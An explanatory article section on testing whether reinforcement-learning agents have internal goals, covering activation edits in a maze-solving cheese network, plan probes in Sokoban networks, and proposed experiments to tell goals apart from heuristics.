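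They also built an agent that shows how behavioural tests can mislead. It plans its routes with a standard algorithm, using an incomplete model learned from random exploration. In a maze with 625 states, it efficiently fetched a key and unlocked a door when both lay where its model was good. When it had to fetch a pen and write on paper where its model was poor, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Someone who saw only the second task might well have mistaken this planner for a rule-follower.

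### Moving the target inside the network

Researchers can also look for the supposed goal inside the network and edit it. They first find activity that follows the goal, such as a spot of activity that moves when the cheese moves. They then change this activity without changing the picture, and check whether the agent takes a sensible route to the new place. If the network uses a target to choose its route, moving the target should change many actions in a coordinated way. The test could therefore expose a network that works as a lookup table, where changing one entry alters the action in only one situation.

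Mini and colleagues tried this on the maze-solving network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In the rest, it often went towards the corner, although in some it reached neither.

Halfway through the network, the picture has become 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called *channels*. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which the high values follow the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

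The researchers then took a single number in one of these channels, out of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, and set it to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but not always, as is also the case with real cheese.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route to it. The average over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are per-move probabilities rather than success rates. At 0.695 per move, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is only 2.6%, although a mouse can still reach the target after a wrong move.

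The edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner, but at every distance they made the network more likely to take the direct path to the target. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network probably also represent the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues could also make the network ignore the cheese. They recorded its activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity throughout the maze. This greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the fork, and the mouse often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. They report in their original post that using random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect isn't just a result of damaging the network.

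Adding the difference had no effect. The mouse often passes cheese by, so if the edit controlled how much it wants cheese, we would expect adding the difference to make it pursue cheese more often. The result makes more sense if the edit controls whether the network registers cheese at that spot, because registering it twice should change little. The edit would then be an observation intervention made inside the network.

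A commenter on the post raised the same question, asking why the channels should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than a belief about where it is. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a location that depends on where the cheese is. This usage is reasonable, but it would also cover a heuristic of approaching cheese.

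### Several goals or competing heuristics

The statistics on the network's choices give some support to Mini and colleagues' view that the network has several context-dependent goals, but also to the view that it has several heuristics competing for control.

The best predictor of whether the mouse goes for the cheese is how close the cheese is to the top-right corner. Leaving out this distance lowered prediction accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner in another.

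This is easy to explain if the network has a heuristic for approaching cheese that responds most strongly to scenes like those in training. An agent with a fixed desire for cheese would compare the lengths of the routes. To explain the behaviour with goals, we would have to say that the mouse values cheese more when it is near the corner, which seems odd.

The effect of route length is better evidence that the network pursues the cheese. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes in which the cheese was the same straight-line distance from the fork, but the path to it was longer in one. The network was far less likely to go to the cheese when the path was longer. An agent that only reacts to the sight of cheese nearby should behave the same in both mazes.

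The evidence that the network also responds to the straight-line distance to the cheese, regardless of the path, is weaker. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the path to it took more steps, but a greater straight-line distance reduced the likelihood in only nine. In a second set of 10,000 runs of the main network, straight-line distance did not predict the mouse's choice in some of the analyses. The two distances are closely correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate.

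We could learn more from the editing experiment by looking at individual moves, because an average over whole routes mixes moves towards the target with moves away from it. In many mazes, the route to an edited target begins by leading away from it. If the network makes those moves about as reliably as moves towards the target, it is using the target to find a route. If it makes them much less reliably, it is probably just moving in the target's direction.

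### Plans in Sokoban

A planning agent should represent both its target and the steps it intends to take. Researchers have looked for such plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with memory but no separate planner on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. They then trained simple probes to read features from the network's activity. One probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square, with over 90% accuracy for moves 50 steps ahead.

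A probe can find information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity until the probe gave a different answer, and measured how often the network's behaviour changed to match:

| Feature | Accuracy of the probe (F1, out of 100) | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
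| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

(F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

The edits give little support to the idea that the network chooses a box and then a target, which researchers might have concluded from the first column of numbers alone. They don't rule it out, because a network can store the same information in several places, and changing one copy may have no effect. Researchers could also read value estimates from the CoinRun critic and a map from GPT-OSS-20B without showing that either guided the agent's actions.

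Even the edits to the box directions worked only 49.3% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits seemed to fail when they would have led to a simple deadlock, so they tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any worked. This raised the success rate to 82.5%. But three independent attempts at the original rate would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the increase doesn't show that avoiding deadlocks explains the failures.

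The network's behaviour after the edits may be more informative. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. We would expect an agent with a goal to find a new way to solve the level after a disruption. However, Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they had changed only the current square, so information about the original plan may have survived elsewhere in the network.

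In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used interventions on 200 handcrafted levels and also found that such a network forms plans that influence its actions. They think the way it forms plans strongly resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value, and they think, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses the network's filters directly to try to settle how it constructs its plan. The answer affects whether the network counts as a planner in the strict sense, but an agent can have a proxy goal without comparing plans.

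### Time to think

The network also does better with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the first picture for six steps before letting the network act, which increased its success rate by 4.7%. During these steps, the plan that the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate. The network solves some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushes the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early. A fixed rule from pictures to actions would not benefit from seeing the same picture again. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appears during training at the same time as the plans.

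The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. The six extra steps removed about 75% of this early pacing. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The pacing therefore seems mainly to give the network more time.

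Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the plan improves faster during pacing, by 0.96 F1 points per step compared with 0.60 at other times. This is weaker evidence because the plans were worse when pacing began (51 points compared with 68) and so had more room to improve.

These results are good evidence that the network plans, since it prepares long sequences of moves and revises them, but they reveal less about what goal it is pursuing. Finishing a level earned 10 points and placing a box earned 1, and the two usually went together, so the network could be aiming at either. Once it has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. If it does this even when it could still push another box onto a target, finishing the level is probably its goal. Researchers could check this by building unsolvable levels in which one box is still easy to place.

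### New targets and new means

Redirecting an agent by editing a representation shows that the agent uses that representation to choose its actions, but doesn't show whether it would find a new way to the target if the usual one stopped working. The mouse reached its edited targets by walking along corridors, as it had in training.

To test their network on larger puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace its output stage, which accepts only 10 × 10 levels, with one built from their probes. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original limits. It must therefore have learned something that applies beyond the training size, but the larger levels didn't require new means either, because the player still pushed boxes in the usual way. The low success rate is hard to interpret, because the new output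 stage matched the original's choices only 78% of the time on new levels of medium difficulty.

A stronger experiment would combine an internal edit with a new obstacle. Suppose we train an agent to run to the right-hand end of a strip, and give it practice with tunnels only on levels where the target is a flag. We then find the activity that represents the right-hand end and edit it to represent a platform that the agent can reach only by first walking away from it and entering a tunnel. If the agent uses the representation as a goal, it should take the tunnel, but if it merely approaches whatever location is represented, it should stop at the nearest wall.

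We would also need a level with an open path to the platform, to check that the edit redirects the agent at all. Another level, with a flag on the platform, would let us check that the agent can manage the detour. We could make an edit of the same size to unrelated activity to measure how much of the change in behaviour comes from disrupting the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make their agent act at random, and an agent acting at random might miss the tunnel whatever its goal.
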